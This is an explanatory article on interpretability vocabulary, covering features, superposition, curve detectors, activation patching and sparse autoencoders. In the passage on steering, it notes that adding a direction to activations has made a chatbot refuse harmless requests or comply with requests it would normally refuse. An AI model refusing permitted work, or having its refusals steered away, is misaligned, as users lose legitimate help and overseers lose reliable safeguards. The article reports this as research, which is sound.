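# What "feature", "circuit" and "mechanistic" mean in interpretability research

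## What researchers look at inside a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why neural networks produce the outputs they do. A neural network is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts these numbers during training, but they don't choose the numbers themselves, so they don't know how a finished network works just from having built it. Some interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the calculation piece by piece. They often use the terms "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism", but they don't all mean the same things by them.

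"Feature" and "circuit", in the senses used here, came into circulation with "Circuits", a series of articles that began in the online journal *Distill* in 2020. In the opening article, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They argued that it consists of understandable features joined into circuits by the connections between them, but called their claims speculative. A year later, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic applied the same vocabulary to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They called the work mechanistic interpretability and likened it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

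### From a phrase to a prediction

Most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A competent model should continue the phrase "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invented a tiny mechanism for this phrase as a teaching example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Real mechanisms are much messier, but this one is small enough to follow in full.

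The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they do this. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026) that one version of the open model Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Suppose that "Nobel" and "Peace" are one token each. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Each token position then has its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and the layers add to it.

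Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. To update a position, a head scores that position and every earlier one by how well two short vectors match, one computed at the position being updated and one at the position being scored. It turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, blends information from the scored positions in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the position being updated. In the invented mechanism, one head in the first layer always takes information from the previous token, so it copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". The mechanism needs a step like this because nothing else in a transformer moves information between positions.

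The second part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a grid of numbers to get a longer list, typically four times as long. It then passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying by a second grid returns the list to its original length, and the MLP adds the result to the residual stream. In the example, a single entry in the second layer's longer list detects the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the score of "Prize". After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. To write more than one token, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

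Since every part adds its output, the residual stream at any depth is a plain sum:

residual stream after layer *n* = token vector + attention outputs of layers 1 to *n* + MLP outputs of layers 1 to *n*

The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers usually fold into the neighbouring calculations. With that simplification, they can work out how much each head and each MLP contributed to the final vector, which is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of analysis.

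### Weights, activations, neurons and directions

A network's weights are grids of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. When the network processes a particular input, each layer uses its weights to compute a vector of numbers, called an activation. A neuron is a single entry in such a vector where the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, as it does inside an MLP.

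A direction is a line through the space of possible activations, and an activation can lie along it to a greater or lesser degree. In a layer that outputs only two numbers, a direction can be written as an arrow of length one, such as (0.6, 0.8). The dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far an activation lies along that direction. For the activation (3, 4), this is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For (4, −3), it is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so this activation has no component along the direction, although neither of its entries is small. The arrow (1, 0) is also a direction, and an activation's dot product with it is the activation's first number. Every neuron therefore corresponds to a direction, but most directions combine many neurons.

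Researchers have no reason to prefer the individual entries of the residual stream over other directions. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole coordinate system and adjusting the weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically. This does not work inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so researchers have some reason to hope that single neurons there will be meaningful.

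### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves. But the same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, the images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, not a subtle property that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network very hard to understand. If a neuron that responds to five things feeds into another that responds to five things, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships, too many to consider one at a time.

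Researchers found a possible cause in the same network. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car information is spread over several neurons that otherwise mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network needs one fewer neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

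Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, then produced the effect in a network small enough to draw. Its input is a list of five numbers, each standing for one feature, some more important than others. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the five numbers into two and then rebuild the original five:

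*h* = *Wx*, then *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the input, *h* the two-number summary and *x*′ the reconstruction. The grid *W* assigns each feature an arrow in the two-dimensional space. To rebuild a feature, the network takes the dot product of *h* and that feature's arrow, adds a constant from *b*, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Training reduces the squared error, with errors on important features weighted more heavily.

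When all the features are present all the time, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular arrows and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it keeps four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent it keeps all five, and their arrows point to the corners of a pentagon.

Geometry explains why sparsity matters. In a regular pentagon with arrows of length one, a feature that is fully present on its own reads 1 along its own arrow, about 0.31 along each neighbouring arrow, and about −0.81 along the two far ones. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative constant removes the 0.31s, so the network can recover the right answer (slightly longer arrows make up for what the constant takes away). If two features that are not neighbours are fully present together, each reads only 0.19, because their arrows point in partly opposite directions. The absent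 feature between them reads 0.62, which makes the reconstruction worse than useless. But at 90 per cent sparsity, two or more of the five features coincide on only about 8 per cent of inputs, against 26 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity, and the network does better overall by accepting these occasional large errors. Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the two most important features, however sparse the data.

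If the two dimensions were neurons, each would respond to several of the five features, so superposition by itself produces polysemantic neurons. Larger spaces have far more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions *n*, while only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular.

Researchers know less about how much of this applies to real networks than the idea's popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise from their toy model. Four years on, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons form even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They add that sparse autoencoders, the small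 networks that researchers train to separate overlapping directions, can return interpretable results even where there is no superposition. The experimenters also knew that the toy model had five features because they had put them there, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's features or an agreed rule for what counts as one.

### Changing activations to see what happens

A neuron can be active whenever a cat appears without the network using it to recognise cats. To test whether the network uses it, researchers alter the network's calculation and observe how the output changes. Later arguments about what counts as a feature or a circuit rely heavily on three such methods.

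Ablation removes a part's contribution. In the "Nobel Peace" mechanism, setting the attention head's output to zero removes the information about "Nobel" from the position where the model makes its prediction, so the model no longer predicts "Prize". But zero is an arbitrary choice, and if the rest of the network never receives that value in normal use, the damage is little evidence of what the part does. Many researchers therefore substitute the part's average output over many inputs. An average can also be a value that never occurs in normal use. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is at the centre, where no real activation falls. Substituting the part's output from a single other input avoids this problem.

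In activation patching, the researcher chooses that other input deliberately. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second and notes that it answers "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and one position with its saved counterpart. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. In their demonstration, copying a single activation from layer 20, at the token "Tower", changes the answer to "Paris".

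The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version to locate where the model keeps track of language, and with a prompt about the Louvre to locate where it processes the landmark. The experiment can't detect parts that treat both prompts alike, such as any that represent the fact that the answer is a place.

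The direction of copying also matters. Suppose a researcher takes activations from a run on random words and copies them, one part at a time, into the "Nobel Peace" run. (This is the same operation as ablation with a value from another input, and the literature uses both names.) The model stops predicting "Prize" when the head, the neuron or either token vector is replaced, so all of them are necessary. Copying from "Nobel Peace" into the random-word run instead tests which parts are sufficient. Restoring the head alone does not bring "Prize" back, since "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output alone does. Only the neuron is sufficient. If either of two parts can do a job, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so breaking them one at a time may show no effect. Language models do contain such backups, and in one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda report, the backup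 made up for about 70 per cent of what the ablated part had contributed.

Steering pushes an activation along a chosen direction while the weights stay fixed. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes a simple method in which researchers subtract the activation for the prompt "Hate" from the activation for "Love" and add the difference back in while the model writes. Averaging over many contrasting examples gives a more robust vector. In the two-number layer from earlier, adding twice the arrow (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (4, −3) gives (5.2, −1.4), and the reading along that direction rises from 0 to 2. In real models, researchers have used the same arithmetic to make a chatbot refuse harmless requests or comply with ones it would normally refuse. These results are good evidence that the direction influences refusal but much weaker evidence about what normally produces a refusal, because,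 as Barez and colleagues warn, steering can disturb several features at once or work through a route the model does not normally use.

Researchers broadly share these techniques but disagree about how to describe the results. They dispute whether a feature is a property people recognise, a direction an algorithm finds, or a variable the network uses in its computation. They use "circuit" for several kinds of object, and have not settled what tests a proposed circuit must pass or whether only one circuit can pass them. They also disagree about whether "mechanistic interpretability" names a method, a subject, or the group of people who use the phrase.

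## Feature as a property that people can recognise

In the everyday sense, a feature is a property of the input that a person could point to, such as a curve in a photograph or a mention of a bridge in a text. In *Golden Gate Claude*, an announcement for the general public, Anthropic reported finding "millions of concepts" in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and called them features.

Olah and colleagues defined the term more carefully in 2020. Their glossary defined a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any rule that turns an image into a single number. A *meaningful* feature was one that genuinely responds to a property someone could put into words. Under these definitions, experiments could refute the claim that "the features of neural networks are meaningful". If features had to be recognisable to count as features, the claim would be true by definition, and the open question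 would be how much of a network consists of features.

### Three working definitions

Elhage and colleagues wanted "feature" to cover all the properties that researchers had found neurons and directions respond to. In their paper on toy models, they considered three definitions and raised an objection to each.

Under the loosest definition, any function of the input is a feature. "Toy Models of Superposition" objected that some functions seem more basic than others. Suppose one function scores how strongly an image suggests a cat, and another how strongly it suggests a car. The sum and difference of these scores are also functions of the image, and together they carry the same information, since the original scores can be calculated from them. Yet "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures of features. The same features also seem to form reliably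 in different models, which would be odd if no function were more basic than any other.

A narrower definition counts only properties that people understand as features. It fits all the examples the researchers started from, but excludes properties that people don't understand yet. The researchers gave the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold. If AlphaFold relies on a chemical structure that no chemist has described, it would be strange to call that structure a feature only after a chemist understands it, because the program already uses it to make predictions.

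Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular, because researchers identify features by looking for dedicated neurons, but to recognise a neuron as dedicated they must already know that it responds to one feature and not several. "Sufficiently large" means that for each feature there is some size beyond which networks give it its own neuron. The definition doesn't require any single network to have a neuron for every feature, and even very large networks may keep many of their features in superposition. A researcher can therefore confirm that curves are a feature by finding curve neurons in many models above a certain size. Failing to find a neuron for some other property proves little, since a larger network might have one. Elhage and colleagues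 conceded that the definition doesn't help with features that researchers only suspect or see only in superposition, which are most features.

They wrote the paper with this definition in mind but thought it important not to commit to one too early. They cited *Proofs and Refutations*, Imre Lakatos's book about how mathematicians revise their definitions when they find counterexamples. That was sensible for a young field, but later researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits among the things researchers call features, and attributes the variety to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

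### The curve detector

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, are as strong a case as any for naming units after a property that people recognise. One of the network's early layers contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to curves at a different angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) pointed out that "this neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and they defended four of them: that curves themselves cause the neuron to fire, that it responds to many kinds of curves, that it has no other significant function, and that the neurons together cover every angle.

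Part of the evidence that curves cause the neuron to fire came from generated images. The researchers repeatedly adjusted an image to make the neuron fire more strongly, and they got curves every time, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the result can't be a coincidence in the photographs. That was a real worry, because many of the photographs that excited one of the neurons most were of clocks. The researchers also calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed, which they could do because a neuron's value before the final ReLU is a weighted sum of values from that layer. When they drew what those earlier neurons were responding to, the drawings showed curves.

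The researchers drew their own curves to test whether the neurons respond to many kinds. Simple drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neurons tolerated a wide range of radii, but the curve had to have the right orientation. Two straight lines meeting at a corner produced a weak response, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. When they rotated photographs, one neuron's activation faded as the next one's rose.

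They had more trouble showing that a curve neuron does nothing else. Cammarata took the neuron with the clocks and sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each had activated it. Strong activations matched curves well, but they are very rare. The neuron fires on about 11 per cent of image patches, usually weakly, and many of the patches that activate it weakly did not look like curves to Cammarata. The researchers therefore weighted each case by its activation strength, so that one activation of 10 counts as much as ten activations of 1. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's output.

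The remaining 45 per cent is a lot for the best case in the field. The researchers attributed it to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Their drawings of what had excited the neuron revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had passed over, and after hundreds of curves he was seeing afterimages and no longer trusted his eyes. They suggested that in these cases the neuron was better than a person at detecting curves. They may well be right, but if so, human recognition doesn't settle what counts as a curve. The neurons were also fragile, in that changes to a drawn curve that a person would barely notice could move the activation by several standard deviations.

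Olah and colleagues also found evidence in the weights. Each curve detector takes its input largely from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, with positive weights laid out along the shape of the curve and negative weights for curves facing the opposite way. Later neurons use the curve detectors to build circles and spirals, as one would expect. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team used this understanding to set a network's weights by hand, and its neurons responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the trained ones.

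The case is persuasive because the methods have different weaknesses and still agree. A misleading set of photographs would not affect the results from drawn curves, and neither set of images would explain why the weights have the shape of a curve. Curves were also a good example to choose, because they are only a small step from the edge detectors that almost everyone accepts, and it is easy to draw thousands of them. However, Olah and colleagues did not rule out that the neurons respond to some other, rare stimulus, and studying ten neurons took them months instead of the week they had expected.

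Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) described these neurons as probably the best characterised in the network, and showed that the layer also contains other curve features. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed gaps in the angles that the ten neurons covered. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the layer's activations from a long list of units called latents, and found latents that responded to curves at several of the missing angles. The network represented those curves with combinations of neurons. Another neuron in the layer responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into two latents that each responded to one angle and a third that still responded to both. The third shrank when Gorton increased the pressure to use few latents at once. Gorton presented these results as early examples, not a systematic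 survey. They support the idea that the network represents curves, but suggest that the ten neurons are not a complete list of its curve features.

### What counts as one property

Gorton's result also makes it hard to say how many curve features there are. Angles vary continuously, so there could be one feature ("curve"), ten, or any other number. People can recognise both a curve and a curve that opens upwards, so what people can recognise does not determine the number.

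The same difficulty arises with almost any word. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. "Greyhound" could also be a simple concept, or a dog with certain modifications, and it is unclear which of the two is simpler. A network that deals with red, blue and green circles, triangles and squares might have six features, three for colour and three for shape, or nine, one for each combination. Which set it has depends on how the network works, and the everyday definition gives no way to find out, because people recognise "red circle" as easily as "red".

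When researchers call a neuron polysemantic, they rely on an idea of what counts as a single property. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right, which the network detects separately and then combines. Olah and colleagues counted this as one feature with several cases, but they counted a neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs as polysemantic. Few people would disagree with either judgement, but both depend on which things seem related to us. Someone who knew nothing about dogs might see two unrelated shapes in the first neuron.

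In the layer after the curve detectors, Cammarata and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also had puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the researchers decided it was better to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They could not settle the question by experiment alone, and they gave the case as an example of how interpretability can be subjective.

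The everyday meaning still has some use. Some units clearly respond to a narrower range of things than others, and a network may well have a single direction for "dog". But nobody has shown that the world divides into a fixed set of simple properties that could each be matched to a unit in the network, so a definition of "feature" that depends on such a set is poorly supported.

### Firing when the property is present

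Suppose that everyone agrees on the property. A unit can still match it well in one respect and badly in another. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson separated the two:

- Specificity is the probability that the property is present, given that the unit fires.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the unit fires, given that the property is present.

If 100 of 1,000 passages of text are about neuroscience, and a unit fires on 20 passages, 19 of which are about neuroscience, then its specificity is 95 per cent (19 of 20) and its sensitivity is 19 per cent (19 of 100). A researcher who reads only the passages on which the unit fires will find that nearly all are about neuroscience, but will not know that the unit missed 81 other neuroscience passages.

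Researchers often name a unit after the inputs that excite it most, but this is only a partial check on specificity. Anthropic's best-known latent responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the company turned it up, Claude 3 Sonnet's answers began to dwell on the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical response to the research, argues that most of the latent's activations are unrelated to the bridge. Similarly, the curve neuron's strong activations indicate curves far more reliably than its many weak ones. Specificity therefore depends on how strong an activation must be to count as firing.

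Sensitivity is harder to measure, and nobody has a good figure for it, even for the curve detector. Cammarata and colleagues did not report one because clear curves are rare and the neuron is inactive on nearly nine patches in ten, so a small rate of labelling error would greatly distort the result. Suppose that, out of a million patches, 1,000 excite the neuron strongly and are all curves, while 890,000 do not excite it at all. If a labeller mistakenly marks 1 per cent of those 890,000 as curves, the neuron will appear to have missed 8,900 curves and strongly detected only 1,000.

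For language models, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic got round the shortage of labels by having another model do the labelling. They took latents that the company had earlier presented as examples of interpretable features, including ones for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the snippets with a rating of 9 or 10 and counted a latent as having fired if it was active on any token in the snippet, which is a generous test. (They had to leave out the Golden Gate Bridge, because too few snippets mentioned it.)

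Each of the three latents failed to fire on most of the relevant snippets. The brain-science latent did not fire at all on a passage about what stops nerve fibres from regrowing, which Claude had rated 10, and the tourist-attraction latent missed a description of Angkor Wat. Even so, they ranked in the top 0.1 to 10 per cent of latents for sensitivity to their concepts. The more sensitive latents were often harder to name. The most sensitive one for brain science seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, and the researchers could not interpret the most sensitive one for transit. Only one latent, for the history of tourist attractions, fired on every snippet rated 9 or above, and it missed some when the researchers lowered the rating threshold.

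The team asked readers to treat these results as preliminary, and several explanations are possible. Several latents may each cover part of a broad topic. The researchers found one, for instance, that fired near the word "brain", often where the original latent did not. The autoencoder may also have failed to capture part of what the model represents. Or people may have given the latents names that were too broad, in which case a latent might be perfectly reliable for something narrower than "neuroscience".

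Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without naming them. They gave a language model 15 snippets on which a latent fired, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new snippets made the latent fire. They used an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but among 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (6 per cent) fired on no more than half of the new snippets, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Poor imitation does not explain the failures, because human judges in a blind comparison rated 79 per cent of the snippets that failed to make their latent fire as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83 per cent of those that succeeded.

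These figures are much better than Anthropic's, but the tests differed. Anthropic asked whether a latent covers a concept that people had named, while Tian and colleagues asked only whether it covers more text of the kind that already activates it. The models and autoencoders were different too, and Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79 per cent of the latents they sampled because they fired too rarely or stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. Taken together, the two studies probably show that many latents are fairly reliable detectors of something narrower than their names suggest. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, so larger ones will not necessarily solve this problem.

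*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes a definition from Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. This definition requires sensitivity and a causal effect but not specificity, so a unit that responded to both coffee and coffins could meet both conditions for "coffee". The definition also sets no threshold for how many instances are enough, and Anthropic's results show how much depends on that threshold.

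### Properties that nobody can describe

A more familiar version of the AlphaFold objection comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network changes its answer. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, cite work that interprets these alterations as features that are useful to networks and invisible to people. They conclude that a definition should not depend on human understanding, and define features as units of a network's representation that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. This definition allows unfamiliar properties, and perhaps variables that have no meaning in terms of the input. But it again raises the question of whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog", and the answer now depends on how the network represents them.

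Other recent papers differ on whether a feature must be something people can recognise. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, whether or not people recognise it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) limits features to human-interpretable properties, although a model of antibodies seems likely to encode chemistry that nobody has named. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) combines two meanings by defining features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts, which excludes directions with no clear interpretation.

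Barez and colleagues address the problem in their 2026 survey by defining "concept" and "feature" separately. They define a concept as a distinct and reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts. Some concepts are understandable to people, but a concept "need not admit a natural human description". They first use "feature" for "any model representation corresponding to a human-interpretable concept", but their formal definition a few lines later doesn't require the concept to be human-interpretable. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept's presence or expression and is causally relevant to it.

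AlphaFold's hypothetical structure would be a concept, and the network's representation of it would be a feature under the formal definition, but the introductory sentence seems to exclude that representation. The two passages can be reconciled if the sentence is read strictly, since it says that every representation of a human-interpretable concept is a feature but doesn't rule out other features. The survey also notes that most research deals with concepts people readily understand, so the sentence may describe only the usual case. That is a generous reading, and someone who saw only that sentence would reasonably take human understanding to be part of the definition.

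If the formal definition takes priority, the curve in the photograph is the concept, and the feature is whatever represents it inside the network. This is far from the everyday sense of "feature". It also makes some features hard to verify, because to check that a structure predicts a concept, researchers need an independent way of telling when the concept is present. Cammarata did this labelling for curves, and Claude did it for neuroscience. A concept that nobody can describe has no obvious labeller, so researchers can't measure specificity or sensitivity in the usual way, even if the network uses the concept constantly.

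## Feature as a direction found by a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can also search for features without choosing the properties beforehand. They usually do this by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a network's activations, as Gorton did with InceptionV1. This requires no labels, so the SAE could in principle find a direction for a property that nobody can describe. Many papers call the directions an SAE finds "features".

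### How a sparse autoencoder works

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. They recorded 8 billion activations, each a vector of 512 numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct each vector from a few directions in a fixed list. The lists ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions, and they focused on one with 4,096.

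An autoencoder makes two calculations:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *a*), then *x*′ = *Df* + *b*

The encoder multiplies the activation *x* by the grid *E* and adds the constants *a*, which gives one number for each of the 4,096 units. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, and a unit is active if its number is positive. Each unit has a column in the grid *D*, which is an arrow of length one in activation space. To compute the reconstruction *x*′, the decoder multiplies each unit's arrow by that unit's number, adds up the results and adds the constants *b*. If only two units are active, at 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction is three times the first unit's arrow plus half of the second's, plus *b*.

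Training adjusts both grids and both sets of constants to reduce this quantity:

loss = |*x* − *x*′|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all *m* units' activations multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the error term, the units would not have to preserve any information about the activation, and without the penalty, the autoencoder could use many small numbers on every input. The penalty is essential because 512 numbers can't determine 4,096. Many combinations of arrows add up to the same vector, and the penalty favours those with a small total activation.

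The vectors must have length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making the activations sparser. Halving every unit's activation and doubling the length of every vector would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

Later designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each unit its own threshold and treats the unit as inactive below it. Its penalty depends on the number of active units, however strongly they activate. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a substantial fraction of units that are still active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens and are hard to interpret from their activations alone.

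The loss does not measure whether a unit means anything to people, or what the network later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues considered it an advantage to leave out the later effects, because they could then use them to check the results. They also deliberately avoided more powerful algorithms, because they feared these might extract information from the activations that the network itself could not use.

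### From "feature" to "latent"

Bricken and colleagues used the word "feature" both for what they were looking for and for what their method returned. They first supposed that there is a basic set of meaningful directions from which all the others can be built, and wrote that "we call these directions features". They then used the same word for the columns of the decoder. They took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

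*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which came out a few weeks earlier, distinguished the autoencoder's vectors, called "dictionary features", from the hypothetical originals, called "network features". The aim was to learn a dictionary with a close match for every network feature. "Dictionary" is still a common name for an autoencoder's list of directions.

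The proposal to say "latent" instead of "feature" came from Google DeepMind. In 2024 the company released more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, with more than 30 million units in total. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes the collection, calls the learned directions latents to distinguish them from the conceptual features that supposedly make up a model's representations. Lewis Smith, a member of the team, explained the reasons more fully in *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, using the example of whether a network has a feature for numbers. Researchers can ask whether the network represents numbers in any localised way, what form that representation takes, and whether a latent in a particular autoencoder captures it. Calling the latent "the number feature" assumes the answers before the experiments are done.

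The field has only partly adopted the proposal. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) reserves "latent" for the learned component and "feature" for the property it may capture. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably. The meaning of "latent" also varies a little. Gemma Scope uses it for the direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) follows Gemma Scope's usage but applies the word to the number that multiplies the direction. Others use it for the whole unit, including its encoder row and decoder column. This variation rarely causes confusion, but the encoder row, which determines when a latent fires, does not always correspond to the same property as the decoder column, which determines what the latent adds.

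### Six latents or nine

The features a researcher finds by training a sparse autoencoder and looking at its latents may depend on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using the example of a network that deals with objects in three colours and three shapes. The network might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination, and the everyday definition of a feature can't settle which.

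Suppose that the network represents colour and shape separately. Its activation has six entries, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, and the activation for a blue square is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). An autoencoder with six latents can give each entry its own direction. It rebuilds the blue square's activation perfectly by setting the "blue" and "square" latents to 1 each, so the latent values add up to 2.

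An autoencoder with nine latents can have one for each combination. The arrow for "blue square" must have length one, so it is (0, 0, 0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), where 0.71 is 1 divided by the square root of 2. Setting this one latent to 1.41 also rebuilds the blue square perfectly, because 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. The activations now add up to 1.41 instead of 2. The reconstruction error is zero with either six or nine latents, so the loss is just the penalty, which is λ times the sum of the activations. If λ is 0.1, the loss for every object is 0.2 with six latents and 0.141 with nine, which is 29 per cent lower.

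| | Six separate latents | Nine compound latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents for a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Their activations | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.141 |

The encoder can keep the other eight latents inactive. For the "blue square" latent, it can multiply the "blue" and "square" entries by 1.41 each and subtract 1.41. A blue square gives 1.41 + 1.41 − 1.41 = 1.41. A blue circle gives 1.41 − 1.41 = 0, and a red circle gives a negative number, which ReLU sets to zero.

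The other designs have the same bias toward compound latents. A penalty that counts active latents falls from 2 to 1 when one compound replaces a separate colour and shape, and a TopK autoencoder that allows only one active latent needs the compounds to rebuild the objects perfectly. An autoencoder with only six latents has too few for all nine compounds, so it would probably learn the separate colours and shapes. The size of the dictionary would therefore determine whether a researcher found six features or nine in the same network. A "blue square" latent would also be poor evidence that the network has a "blue square" feature, because the larger autoencoder would learn that latent whether or not the network had the feature.

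### What larger dictionaries find

When Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 512 latents on the activations of a real model, they found one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. They found three with 4,096 latents and many more with 16,384, and called this feature splitting. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

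They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries merge similar features from this set. On this view, splitting is harmless, since a researcher who wants more detail can train a larger autoencoder. However, they noticed that the latents did not form a simple tree, as some latents in larger dictionaries seemed to combine several from smaller ones, the way "blue square" combines "blue" and "square".

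Leask and colleagues tested whether such a set could be canonical, meaning unique, complete and made up of units that can't be broken down further. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They then added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it got worse, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information and the added latent duplicated it.

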